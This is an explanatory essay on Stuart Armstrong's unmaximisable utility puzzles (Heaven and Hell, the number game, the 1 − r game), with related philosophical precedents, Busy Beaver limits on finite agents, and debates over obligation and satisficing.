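# Choosing when no option is best: Stuart Armstrong's unmaximisable utility puzzles

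## What are the puzzles, and why does none of them have a best answer?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard form is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides this theory into three components: a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome; a probability function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each event; and a norm that ranks acts by their expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an act with a one-in-four chance of an outcome worth 8, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 2. According to the theory, a rational agent takes the act with the highest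 expected utility.

That advice can be followed only if some act ranks highest. Stuart Armstrong's *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* describes three choices in which none does. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted the piece on 1 February 2013 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. A choice is unmaximisable if every available option is worse than some other available option. All three of Armstrong's choices are unmaximisable, although they look quite different at first.

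### The three offers

In the Heaven and Hell puzzle, a person dies and God offers them a deal: one day in Hell, then two days in Heaven, then Purgatory forever. Purgatory's utility is exactly midway between that of Heaven and that of Hell. The person accepts. At the end of that day, and of each further day in Hell, God offers two more days in Heaven later in exchange for one more day in Hell now. If the person refuses, they get the days in Heaven they have earned so far, and God never repeats the offer.

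Let a day in Heaven be worth +1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. Someone who takes one deal and then stops gets −1 + 2 = 1, and someone who takes n deals gets −n + 2n = n. Each extra deal adds 1, so stopping after n + 1 deals is always better than stopping after n. But a person who acts on this reasoning every evening never stops and never reaches Heaven. Their running total falls by 1 each day, and Armstrong scores the result as −∞.

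The payoff rises without end as stopping is delayed, but never stopping has the lowest payoff in the problem. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this "discontinuity at infinity". Each choice in a sequence seems justified by plausible principles, but the sequence converges on a limit choice worth far less than the value the utilities approach.

Armstrong describes the trap in terms of dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well however things turn out, and sometimes better. Armstrong writes that leaving Hell is always dominated by staying. This is true if staying means leaving a night later, since leaving on any night is worse than leaving on the next. But leaving tonight is not worse than staying for ever. As a commenter on Armstrong's post observed, accepting endlessly gives the lowest utility on offer, and any other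 plan improves on it. The nightly comparisons are all correct, but they don't show that one should stay for ever or identify a night on which to leave.

The other two puzzles have no sequence of days. Both feature Omega, the imaginary and fully reliable being who makes the offers in LessWrong thought experiments. In the number game, an immortal agent names any natural number and Omega grants that much utility. Whatever the agent names, the next number up would have yielded more. In the 1 − r game, the agent names any real number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r. Naming 0.1 yields 0.9, naming 0.05 yields 0.95, and r/2 always yields more than r. In both games, Omega also compensates the agent for any utility lost in deciding, such as the time it takes to choose a number and spell it out, and then departs.

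### A ceiling that no option reaches

The natural suspect is unbounded utility. In the Heaven and Hell puzzle and in the number game the available payoffs have no upper limit, and it seems no wonder that the agent cannot find the top of a scale that has none. Armstrong included the 1 − r game to clear that suspect. Nothing in it pays as much as 1. The number 1 is the supremum of the payoffs, the least number that no option's utility exceeds: take any smaller number, say 1 − e, and naming r = e/2 already beats it. A supremum is a maximum only if some option reaches it, and here the only number that would earn exactly 1 is r = 0, which the rules exclude. (An agent could also name 50 and receive −49, so as stated the payoffs do run down without limit. Restricting r to numbers no greater than 1 removes those silly options and leaves the puzzle as it was.)

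Armstrong concludes that the problems arise "not because of unbounded utility, but because of unbounded options". A bounded version of the Heaven and Hell puzzle also supports this. Another commenter proposed leaving Hell out and having God add less time in Heaven for each wait: one day for the first, half a day for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. The total approaches two days but never reaches it, so there is still no best time to stop waiting.

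The number game and the 1 − r game are equivalent as long as every outcome is certain, as one reader of the post noticed. Replacing each payoff u in the 1 − r game with 1/(1 − u) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000, and keeps the options in the same order. The games stop being equivalent once the agent has to weigh risks, because then only the zero and the unit of a utility scale can be changed freely, and this replacement changes more than those. But whether a choice has a best option depends only on how the options are ranked, not on whether their payoffs are bounded.

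The slogan "unbounded options" oversimplifies a little, because an agent can have infinitely many options and still have a best one. If Omega paid 1/n for naming n, the best choice would be 1. Armstrong's full statement covers this case by adding that the set of available utilities must have no maximum. Unbounded utility doesn't cause the problem by itself either. An agent who always wants more, but who can only name numbers up to 1,000, does best by naming 1,000. Infinitely many options are necessary for there to be no best option, but they are not sufficient, and unbounded utility is neither necessary nor sufficient.

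A best option is sure to exist in two standard cases. If there are finitely many options, the agent can find the best by going through them one at a time and keeping the better of each pair. If there are infinitely many, a best option still exists when the options form a closed and bounded set and utility varies continuously across it. A set of numbers is bounded if it fits between two fixed numbers, and closed if it contains every point that its members approach. Each puzzle fails to meet one of these conditions.

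| Choice | Options | Payoff | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 1, 2, 3, … | n | The options are not bounded |
| 1 − r game | every r above 0, up to 1 | 1 − r | The options are not closed: they approach 0, which is missing |
| Heaven and Hell | stop after 0, 1, 2, … deals, or never | n, or −∞ for never | Utility is not continuous at "never" |

The options in the last row can be placed on a line, with "stop after n deals" at n/(n + 1), which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and "never stop" at 1. These points form a closed and bounded set, because the set includes 1, the point they approach. No option is best, because the payoff rises with each additional deal but collapses at "never stop".

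A purer example of the same fault comes from moral philosophy. In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz describes a dial, credited to Blake Barley, that an agent can set anywhere from 0 to 1. Either extreme brings disaster, but in between, the higher the setting, the better the result. The set of options is closed and bounded, and the results can have bounded utility too, so the only fault is the sudden drop at 1. Such cases violate what logicians who study obligation call the "limit assumption". Muñoz also points out that the tempting rule that one must pick the best option gives no guidance about the dial, so it doesn't even rule out the two disastrous settings.

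### Does the refund bring unbounded utility back in?

Omega's refund is essential to the 1 − r game. Suppose there were no refund and saying each decimal place took a little effort, which reduced utility by 0.001. The smallest number with k decimal places would then give 1 − 10⁻ᵏ − 0.001k, which is 0.988 for two places, 0.996 for three and 0.9959 for four, so three places would be best. The number game hardly needs the refund, because one more digit multiplies the prize by about ten for the same small loss of utility. An immortal agent would go on adding digits with or without it.

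The refund therefore matters most in the game that is supposed to show that unbounded utility isn't to blame. This supports one commenter's complaint that Armstrong, by refunding utility, comes close to smuggling unbounded utility back in. If each digit takes away 0.001 units of utility, an agent who spells out a million decimal places loses 1,000 units in pursuit of a prize worth less than 1, and Omega has to give the 1,000 back. Longer numbers need larger refunds, without limit, even though the agent always ends up with less than 1 unit.

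The commenter's own remedy, assuming that naming a number takes no effort, is enough. Every payoff (with r no greater than 1) then lies between 0 and 1, no compensation is needed, and r/2 is still a better choice than r. Armstrong could even keep the refund if each digit took half as much effort as the one before, because the total effort would then never reach 0.002. The complaint is therefore right about how Armstrong set up the game, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion.

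Another version from the same discussion needs only two outcomes. The agent names a number n and goes to Hell with probability 1/n, otherwise to Heaven. With Heaven at +1 and Hell at −1, the expected utility is 1 − 2/n, which rises towards 1 as n grows but never reaches it. This version helps answer the suspicion that the 1 − r game depends on infinitely fine differences in value, since the agent here only has to tell Heaven from Hell.

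Another participant dismissed the 1 − r game because it seemed to match no real-world problem. Someone replied with the example of a machine that gets utility 1 for making one paperclip and then switching itself off, and 0 otherwise. If the machine were unsure whether it had succeeded, it could always check once more before shutting down. The objector answered that nobody would have reason to build such a machine. That may be true, but the game only has to be coherent to show that bounded payoffs can lack a maximum.

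### Earlier versions

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) retells an older puzzle like Armstrong's, which the philosopher John Pollock published in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves for ever. Whichever day its owner chooses to drink it, the wine would be better a day later, but an owner who always waits never tastes it.

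Edward Gracely's "Devil's offer" followed in 1988. Bertram (2003) retells a puzzle of the same type in *Gambling with the devil*. A soul in Hell may gamble for freedom exactly once. The devil tosses one coin if the soul gambles on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and so on, and frees the soul if at least one coin lands heads. The chance of release over the first four days is 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16, and it keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. If one more day of torment always counts for less than a slightly better chance of escaping an eternity of it, the soul always has a reason to wait.

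The closest precedent for the number game is a 1994 example from Christoph Fehige, which Muñoz reports in a footnote. A man called John only has to say a natural number aloud, and that many people are saved from starving. Fehige's version is harder to dismiss than Omega's because, whatever number John picks, he could have saved more people by naming a larger one.

The Heaven and Hell puzzle is nearly identical to "Trumped", the opening case of *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), a draft that *Mind* published in revised form in 2004. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God repeatedly offers him two days in Heaven for one in Hell. By accepting each time, Trump spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues trace the story to a 1997 paper by Arntzenius and McCarthy and cite related work by Pollock and Gracely. Their own interest is in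 binding, which means making it certain now that one will act in a given way later.

Peter Vallentyne's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simplified version of the story. At each time n, an agent either produces n units of value, after which the world produces no more, or postpones. An agent who always postpones produces nothing. The revised entry, by Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), distinguishes single choices among infinitely many options from infinite sequences of choices with finitely many options each. Armstrong's puzzles include both kinds.

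A LessWrong discussion of *The Doubling Box* in 2012, the year before Armstrong's post, considered how much that difference matters. A sealed box holds a token worth one unit of utility, and its contents double every day until its immortal owner opens it. An owner who never opens it gets nothing. One commenter reduced the problem to the number game by ruling out "never open", which is plainly bad, leaving a free choice of how many days to wait. The sequence of daily choices doesn't matter if the owner can pick a day and keep to it, but an owner who decides again each morning risks never opening the box, because each postponement looks reasonable.

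*The Doubling Box* also considers two simple solutions. The first is to bound the owner's utility, but this fails for a box worth 5 on the first day, 7.5 on the second and 8.75 on the third, with its value always rising towards a bound of 10. The second is to care less about the distant future. This solves the Heaven and Hell puzzle as stated, since a person who valued each day one per cent less than the day before would do best to stop after twenty deals. But whoever makes the offers can raise them, and the box's contents can grow fast enough to offset any discounting that leaves every future day with some weight. *The Doubling Box* instead proposes treating the owner as a machine with finitely many states, an idea Armstrong's post develops at length.

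## Can a physical agent escape by choosing a policy?

Someone who accepts every one of God's deals makes a sensible choice each evening and ends up with the worst result on offer. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with a story about money. At 12:00 the Bank of Russia offers Donald ten roubles, numbered 1 to 10, if he burns number 1. At 12:30 it offers him the next ten if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds, which is now number 2. It makes a similar offer at 12:45 and so on, with infinitely many offers before 1:00. Donald accepts them all, and each one leaves him nine roubles richer. At 1:00 he has nothing, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on for every rouble.

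Donald goes wrong by valuing each offer on its own, without considering which later offers he will accept. If he accepts infinitely many of them, he will finish with no roubles whether or not he takes the first ten. Likewise, days earned in Heaven are worth something only to a person who eventually stops and collects them.

### Satan's apple

Even an agent who thinks ahead can end up badly off. Arntzenius and colleagues built a harder case, "Satan's apple", to show this. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She eats whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which she values more than any amount of apple. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes the first piece worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and sets the cost of expulsion at 10. Taking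 nothing is then worth 0, taking the first ten pieces about 0.999, and taking everything 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can take piece 1 as well and still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, God will expel her anyway, and piece 1 is some consolation. Taking piece 1 therefore dominates refusing it. But the same is true of every other piece, so if Eve follows the advice throughout, she takes them all and is expelled.

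Suppose Eve must choose her whole selection at once. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Satan's inference is safe only in finite cases, and illustrate this with clothes. If one pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of shirt, socks and shoes, the best outfit must include it, since swapping in the green pair would improve any outfit without it. This argument works only if there is a best outfit. Eve has no best selection, because she can always add one more piece to a finite one. Rationality therefore doesn't require her to take every piece just because taking each one dominates refusing it.

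If the pieces come one after another, the outcome depends on whether Eve can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she might commit at the start to taking only the first million pieces. She still has no best plan, but she avoids ruin. If she can't bind herself, what she should do depends on what she believes about her later choices. If she thinks that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she should take piece 1 and, for the same reason, every other piece.

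Arntzenius and colleagues accept that such an Eve is perfectly rational and gets herself expelled. To make this more palatable, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best advice from that cubicle is to take piece 37.

Binding also has to be very strong to help, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every piece, but each time there is an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she takes it anyway. Over infinitely many pieces, she will lapse infinitely often with probability 1, and so lose the Garden.

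Meacham objects to this defence of standard decision theory. The defence seems to rest on the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if only agents who cannot bind themselves run into it. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle, shows that it would affect several other debates in decision theory, and argues for rejecting it.

Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent may have an extra option that takes it straight to a plan's outcome, or it may have only the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Arntzenius and colleagues need the extra option. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent who follows standard decision theory at every step, because the theory recommends taking piece 1,000,001 when it arrives, whatever the agent planned.

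The Heaven and Hell puzzle is easier to escape than Satan's apple in one respect, because a single refusal ends the offers for good and so binds the agent. But an agent who reconsiders every evening, and correctly foresees what it would do on later evenings, can't be rational on all of them. (This argument is new and doesn't come from Armstrong or from Arntzenius and colleagues.) Suppose the agent would leave on the tenth evening. That is rational only if it would otherwise stay for ever, since leaving on any later evening would be better. But an agent who would otherwise stay for ever ought to leave on the eleventh evening too, if it were still there, and in that case it shouldn't leave on the tenth. If instead the agent would never leave, it ought to leave tonight. Either way, on some evening the agent ought to do something other than what it would do, so it needs to make a decision that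 it won't reopen.

### Armstrong's hour of thinking

*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* seeks a solution in the agent's physical make-up. Armstrong's "naturalism" is the assumption that an agent's decisions result from deterministic or random physical processes, with no free will outside the laws of nature.

1. A deterministic agent receives God's first offer and sits down for an hour to think about it.
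2. The agent's present decision settles its whole future, because each later state follows from the one before.
3. The agent doesn't have to reach a grand decision yet. It only has to make an interim one, such as picking a number N and accepting deals until day N, promising to refuse every deal, accepting today's deal and hoping that something turns up, singing to itself, or putting the matter off for another hour.
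4. In an hour it can consider only finitely many interim decisions.
5. It can estimate how much utility each of them will ultimately lead to.
6. A finite list of estimates has a highest member, and the agent chooses that.

Random processes make no difference to the argument, Armstrong adds, because the agent can compare expected utilities instead.

The estimates depend on what the agent knows about itself. Someone with no self-discipline may expect to accept every deal once they have accepted one, and should refuse immediately. Someone who always keeps resolutions can pick a large N and count on leaving then. This person doesn't share the belief that ruined Eve, who was certain that her present choice had no influence on later ones. But even if an agent's present state determines its whole future, its present resolutions may have no effect on that future. Armstrong allows for this, noting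 that if an agent can't direct its own thoughts, all its interim decisions have the same expected utility.

Armstrong treats the length of the hour as a matter of convenience, and remarks that with one-second steps the decision to think more would nearly always win. Yet if thinking uses up nothing the agent values and usually turns up a better plan, thinking for another hour could also win every time. Each hour's list has a best option, but choosing the best option every hour can go wrong, just as choosing the best option every night does. Armstrong guards against this by requiring the estimates to cover the agent's whole future. This works for agents that predict their own behaviour well, because an agent that foresees endless postponement should give it a low score.

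More formally, Armstrong describes the agent as choosing a policy, a rule fixed in advance that settles what it will do at every later decision. In effect it chooses among the different agents it could become. Armstrong suggests several policies:

- Count the days, and refuse as soon as you lose count.
- Refuse each day with some chosen probability.
- Work out how long a machine like yourself can run before it falls into a loop, and refuse shortly before that.
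- Since you probably can't work that out, use a fast-growing but computable function, such as the Ackermann function, to set the day.
- Use the same function to count down the days you spend devising a policy, and then carry the policy out.
- Refuse immediately, because any other plan carries some risk of a loop.
- Accept every deal, and rely on eventually giving God the wrong answer by accident.

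The assessment of the last two policies depends heavily on scoring endless Hell as −∞. If a plan has even one chance in a trillion of never ending, its expected utility is −∞, so refusing immediately, which has utility 0, is better. An agent that can't be certain of its own reliability would then have to turn down even the first deal.

Accidents can remove this risk, for the same reason that they ruin Eve. Accidentally taking infinitely many pieces is fatal to her, while a single accidental refusal is enough to get out in the Heaven and Hell puzzle. An agent who means to accept every deal, but has an independent chance of 0.0000001 of refusing by mistake each evening, will leave with probability 1, after about ten million days on average. Leaving is no longer certain if the chance shrinks too fast. For example, if it is 1/4 on the first evening and then halves each evening, the agent has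 a better than even chance of staying for ever.

Armstrong concludes that "some agents are just better than others". In a finite problem, any patient agent can find the best option. In these puzzles, an agent with a better decision algorithm will outperform another with the same memory, and an agent with more memory has a higher maximum. Armstrong therefore prefers to speak of infinitely many possible agents, each of which can get a different amount from the same offers, rather than infinitely many options for one agent.

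Armstrong compares this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer can run exactly. For any computable agent that approximates AIXI, another computable agent approximates it better and so gets a higher expected utility. The comparison fits the 1 − r game best. No permitted r achieves the payoff of 1 and no real program matches AIXI, but both are well-defined ideals, which the number game lacks.

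### How long can a finite machine hold out?

Armstrong ties each agent's maximum to its Busy Beaver number, which he describes as roughly the longest that a finite-state agent can go on without falling into an infinite loop. Strictly, Busy Beaver numbers are defined for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape, on which they read and write symbols one at a time. The Busy Beaver number S(k) is the largest number of steps that any machine with k states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before halting.

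No algorithm can compute S(k) for every k, as *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains. With such an algorithm, we could tell whether any k-state machine halts by running it for S(k) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given machine halts.

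Mathematicians have proved the first five individual values: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer, using a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Their proof established the first new value in over 40 years.

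The sixth value is still unknown. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, researchers had yet to determine whether 608 machines halt as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The current record-holder runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps, where 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below. Such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). For 748 states, Blanchard and colleagues explain that the value, S(748), cannot be proved from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory.

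Armstrong applies these numbers to agents who acquire no further resources in Hell, but such agents have no unlimited tape, so their limit is far lower and easy to find. If the numbers did set the limit, no agent of any complexity could work out when to leave. The calculations below, for agents without a tape, are new and do not come from Armstrong or the Busy Beaver literature.

If a deterministic agent has k internal states, no outside memory and the same offer every evening, it must leave within k days or never. Its state each day determines whether it leaves that evening and, if it stays, its state the next day. If it hasn't left after k days, it must have repeated a state by day k + 1. From a repeated state it does exactly what it did before, so it cycles through the same states forever without leaving.

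This limit can still be enormous. An agent with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states and could stay for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ days. It can reach the limit with a counter that runs through all the states, without luck or an uncomputable number. The same reasoning applies to the number game. If an agent has k states and its state determines each digit it speaks, it must finish within k digits or go on for ever, so the largest number it can name is k nines in a row.

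The assumption that every offer is the same matters because differences between offers could serve as outside memory. If God announced the agent's total each evening, for example, an agent who could count only to twenty could wait until the total had twenty digits.

Randomness helps the agent much more than one might expect from Armstrong's remark that it changes nothing, though his post also says that some probabilistic strategies may improve performance. One commenter proposed asking God for dice whenever the agent loses count, and leaving only if they all come up 1. With ten ordinary dice and one throw a day, this takes 6¹⁰ days on average, or about 60 million, and the agent doesn't have to remember anything from one day to the next.

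A fair coin is enough. Suppose the agent flips one each day and leaves after k heads in a row. It needs k states, one for each possible current run of heads from 0 to k − 1. To get k heads in a row, it must first get k − 1 and then flip again, and half the time it has to start over. The average wait for k heads is therefore twice the wait for k − 1, plus 2, which works out at 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 days. For k = 20 this is 2,097,150 days, or about 5,700 years. Without a coin, an agent with 20 states lasts at most 20 days. (The coin could in theory never produce the run, but this has probability 0, and the calculation gives it no weight.)

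| States | No coin or tape: longest stay before leaving, in days | Fair coin, waiting for a run of heads as long as the number of states: average stay, in days | Turing machine with unlimited tape: most steps before halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 107 |
| 5 | 5 | 62 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 6 | 126 | unknown, but more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 |

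Armstrong claims that one implementable policy yields the most utility. Apart from possible ties, this is correct as long as there are a finite number of possible machines. An agent with k states and one fair coin flip a day can be built in (k + 1)²ᵏ ways, because after each result in each state it can enter any of the k states or leave. With two states, there are 81 possible agents. Some of them risk staying for ever, so their average utility is −∞. The others have finite averages, and at least one of them has the highest.

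The original problem returns if the agent can use coins of any bias. An agent with a single state, who leaves each evening with probability p, stays for 1/p days on average. That is 1,000 days if p is one in a thousand and 2,000 if p is half that. There is again no best choice, because lowering p always helps unless it reaches 0, when the agent stays for ever, which is a disaster. Naturalism doesn't rule this out, because a random physical process is as lawful as a deterministic one, and the assumption doesn't restrict its probabilities to a finite list. Making the options finite requires something else, such as a limit on the coins available or on how many the agent can consider in an hour.

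### Do the agent's limits solve the puzzle or avoid it?

One of the first comments on Armstrong's post complained that looking for limits in storage or computing power "is only avoiding the real problem". Utility can't be maximised where it has no maximum, the commenter argued, just as nobody can find the largest integer. (A later reader took the same thought further, to the conclusion that perfect rationality does not exist.)

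Armstrong concedes that the argument doesn't help God, or any being capable of hypercomputation (computing what no Turing machine can), because such a being has infinitely many policies to choose from. But an agent can have the same problem without hypercomputation. Suppose an ordinary computer has unlimited memory and can choose its own program. For every N, it can run a program that leaves on day N, so it has no best program, even though each of these programs is computable.

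But every real chooser has limits. Arntzenius and colleagues call banning infinite sets of options from decision theory a "craven line of retreat", because such a ban seems ad hoc. Armstrong's argument is not open to quite the same charge, because he allows God to offer infinitely many deals and excludes only responses that an actual agent couldn't carry out. Decision theory normally excludes these too. For example, swimming out to rescue someone is not an option for a person who can't swim.

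In ordinary problems, however, extra abilities eventually stop mattering. A person choosing among ten jobs gains nothing from having more memory than it takes to compare them. In the Heaven and Hell puzzle, every addition changes the answer. One more bit of memory doubles the number of states, and so doubles how long a deterministic agent without outside memory should stay. Armstrong's closing advice is to estimate the largest integer you can compute and store, and to endure Hell for that many days. This is a real answer for an agent with a fixed memory and no way to add to it, which the commenter overlooks. But most agents can add to their memory. A person in Hell might make marks on a wall, but must then decide how many to make before leaving, and no number is best if the wall is endless.

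## What should one choose when every option can be bettered?

Suppose the wall is endless and the person marking it never tires, or that an agent in the number game can name any number without effort or mistakes. The agent's own limits then no longer rule out any options. It still has to name a number, because silence earns nothing and even naming 1 is better.

### If only the best will do

Under the simplest rule, an option is permissible only if no other available option is better. In the number game, this rule forbids every number, because a larger one is always available. A LessWrong commenter in 2012 called such a case a moral dilemma for the system of rules, meaning that the system forbids every possible action. The commenter noted that bounding the agent's utility doesn't help, because there is also no largest real number below a bound such as 30. Only an agent whose utilities take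 finitely many values is safe from this sort of offer. For example, a program that stores utility as a 32-bit whole number would ask for 4,294,967,295 units, the most it can represent.

The same difficulty arises in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. On a common definition, an act is obligatory if the agent performs it in all the best possible worlds. This definition relies on the limit assumption, which says roughly that a series of better and better worlds eventually reaches some that no other world surpasses. *The Limit Assumption* reports that David Lewis formulated the assumption in 1973 and again in 1981, and argues that no single version of it is correct. The assumption fails in the number game, which has no best worlds. Anything is then trivially true in all the best worlds, so the agent is obliged both to name 7 and not to name 7. If the definition also requires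 that a best world exist, nothing is obligatory. Muñoz cites Christoph Fehige's view that no account of cases without a best option is flawless.

*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble 2003) uses a definition of obligation that doesn't require a best world. An act is obligatory if it happens in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. The agent therefore ought to name a number above 1,000, because it does so in the world where it names 1,001 and in every world at least as good. The definition also forbids the two disastrous settings of Muñoz's dial. But it implies that, for every number, the agent ought to name a larger one. The agent can meet any finite set of these obligations, but not all of them.

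Goble also shows that adding the limit assumption to standard deontic logic produces no new theorems. Each formula in the logic is finite, so none can describe a clash among infinitely many obligations.

### Is the agent at fault?

In *The Number Choosing Game* (2016), Chris Leong, who posted on LessWrong as Casebash, concludes from the number game that no agent is perfectly rational. Leong defines perfect rationality as the ability to maximise utility. An agent who names x + 1 is more rational than an otherwise identical agent who names x, so there is always a more rational agent. Like Armstrong, Leong adds a bounded version, with numbers below 100, and confines the claim to hypothetical worlds. Leong argues that the laws of logic alone don't guarantee that a perfectly rational agent can exist.

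Several readers replied that the problem itself is at fault. One cited linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under constraints. A solver may find that nothing meets the constraints, find the best value, or find that the value can rise without limit. The last result is a correct answer, not a defect in the solver. Another reader asked whether a perfectly rational agent should be able to find a negative integer greater than 2.

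Leong answered that the player, unlike the solver, still has to name a number after declaring the problem unsolvable, and that some numbers are much better than others.

Philosophers of religion have had a very similar argument about God. They ask whether a creator is morally flawed for making a world worse than it could have, if for every world it could make there is a better one. Kierland and Swenson (2012), in *Ability-based objections to no-best-world arguments*, discuss William Hasker's view that it isn't, because the creator can't avoid making a surpassable world and an agent isn't flawed for what it can't avoid. They think William Rowe has a good reply, which is that the creator didn't have to make this particular surpassable world. Similarly, we can fault an agent for naming 7 when a million was just as easy, even though we can't fault it merely because someone could name a higher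 number.

Kierland and Swenson then disagree. If perfection requires the creator to avoid each world because each has a better alternative, it seems to require avoiding them all. That is impossible, because even doing nothing results in a world, one containing little but the creator. Kierland denies that a requirement to avoid each world implies a requirement to avoid them all when there is no best option, and accepts that the creator will be imperfect whatever it does. Swenson thinks that it does, and that an agent must always have some way to avoid fault, so passing over something better can't always be a flaw. Leong's position is close to Kierland's, and the readers who blamed the problem are closer to Swenson's.

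Part of the LessWrong dispute is only about how to define a perfectly rational agent. If it is one that takes the best option whenever there is one, the number game doesn't count against the existence of such an agent. But the agent can't use this definition to decide which number to name.

In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, God lets a person live for any finite time they like, and a longer life is always better. They hold that the question "What should I do?" has no single answer here, but that one can still rank the choices, because asking for two years is better than asking for one, which is better than asking for none. Leong makes the same comparisons between agents and infers that everyone falls short of perfect rationality, whereas Arntzenius and colleagues set aside the question of what is rational without qualification. In the Heaven and Hell puzzle, their approach ranks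 endless Hell last and leaving after ten days above leaving after two, but it doesn't determine when one should leave.

It also doesn't explain what could lead someone to ask for a particular lifespan. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey placed between two equally attractive bales of hay, which will in practice go to one of them. But someone who asks for 1,000 years has a reason to ask for 1,001 instead, whereas the donkey has no reason to prefer the other bale.

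Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, discusses this harder case using Pollock's EverBetter Wine. Its immortal owner might resolve to drink it by the end of the year and settle on New Year's Eve. Nothing favours that day over the next, but picking some day is better than never deciding, and in that sense the owner acts rationally. However, this defence works only because it groups all the days together. If we separate the first century from all later days, picking a later day is better, and the same is true of the first millennium.

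### Good enough

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets some threshold for being good enough, whether or not it is the best. It seems to suit these puzzles, since the agent can decide that a million is enough and name that number. Whether this is rational depends on why the agent settles.

Schmidtz treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A person walking along a cafeteria counter may take the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. A more calculating diner would work out whether to keep looking. Suppose a better meal would add 5 units of utility, the chance of finding one is 1/10, and looking uses up 1 unit. The expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the unit used up, so the diner should stop. The satisficer avoids the effort of collecting these figures. This is an advantage, because working out the ideal moment to stop comparing toothpastes may waste as much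 time as looking for the ideal toothpaste.

This reasoning doesn't apply when the better option is already available. Schmidtz imagines a seller who receives two offers for a house at once, $200,000 and $210,000, and who prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose the smaller over the larger. Schmidtz reports that the philosopher Michael Slote disagrees, and thinks a seller with modest wants may rationally accept a good offer even if waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk. Schmidtz suspects that this seller seems sensible only because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets.

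Omega's game resembles the two simultaneous offers. The refund covers the effort of thinking and speaking, so the agent saves nothing by ending a search early. An agent who names a million knows it could have named 1,000,001.

In Fehige's starvation example, the refund also prevents John from citing personal sacrifice, another common justification for doing less than the best. In Muñoz's Tradeoff Dial case, a person can choose any number x above 0 and up to 1, then suffers x days of serious pain to spare a stranger 2x days of worse pain. Muñoz holds that every setting is permissible, because the person has a right not to take on pain. John cannot appeal to such a right, because choosing a larger number costs him nothing.

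That leaves the threshold, and it is hard to see where it could come from. Leong's sequel, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, illustrates the problem with an agent who chooses 999. If the only options were 999 and a million, that choice would be irrational. But if the agent can choose any number, someone who demands the best option where there is one, and otherwise accepts anything above some threshold, may have to say that 999 has become a rational choice, although the only change is that better options have been added. Kierland makes the same objection to any cut-off for moral perfection. A satisficer can be consistent by allowing 999 in both cases, as Slote might, but must then defend turning down a free million.

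One reader suggested to Leong that the agent might have wanted only a million units. Leong replied that utility already measures everything the agent wants, so an agent who wanted nothing more couldn't gain more utility. If the agent is an altruist and each unit stands for suffering relieved, the person running the game could illustrate the shortfall by showing the agent a planet of torture victims whom a slightly larger number would have saved.

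Jitendranath's more recent *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) also remarks that any threshold for satisficing is arbitrary, but it mainly concerns finite sets of options. A finite set can lack a best option if the agent can't compare some of the options, or if the agent's preferences are circular, with *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*.

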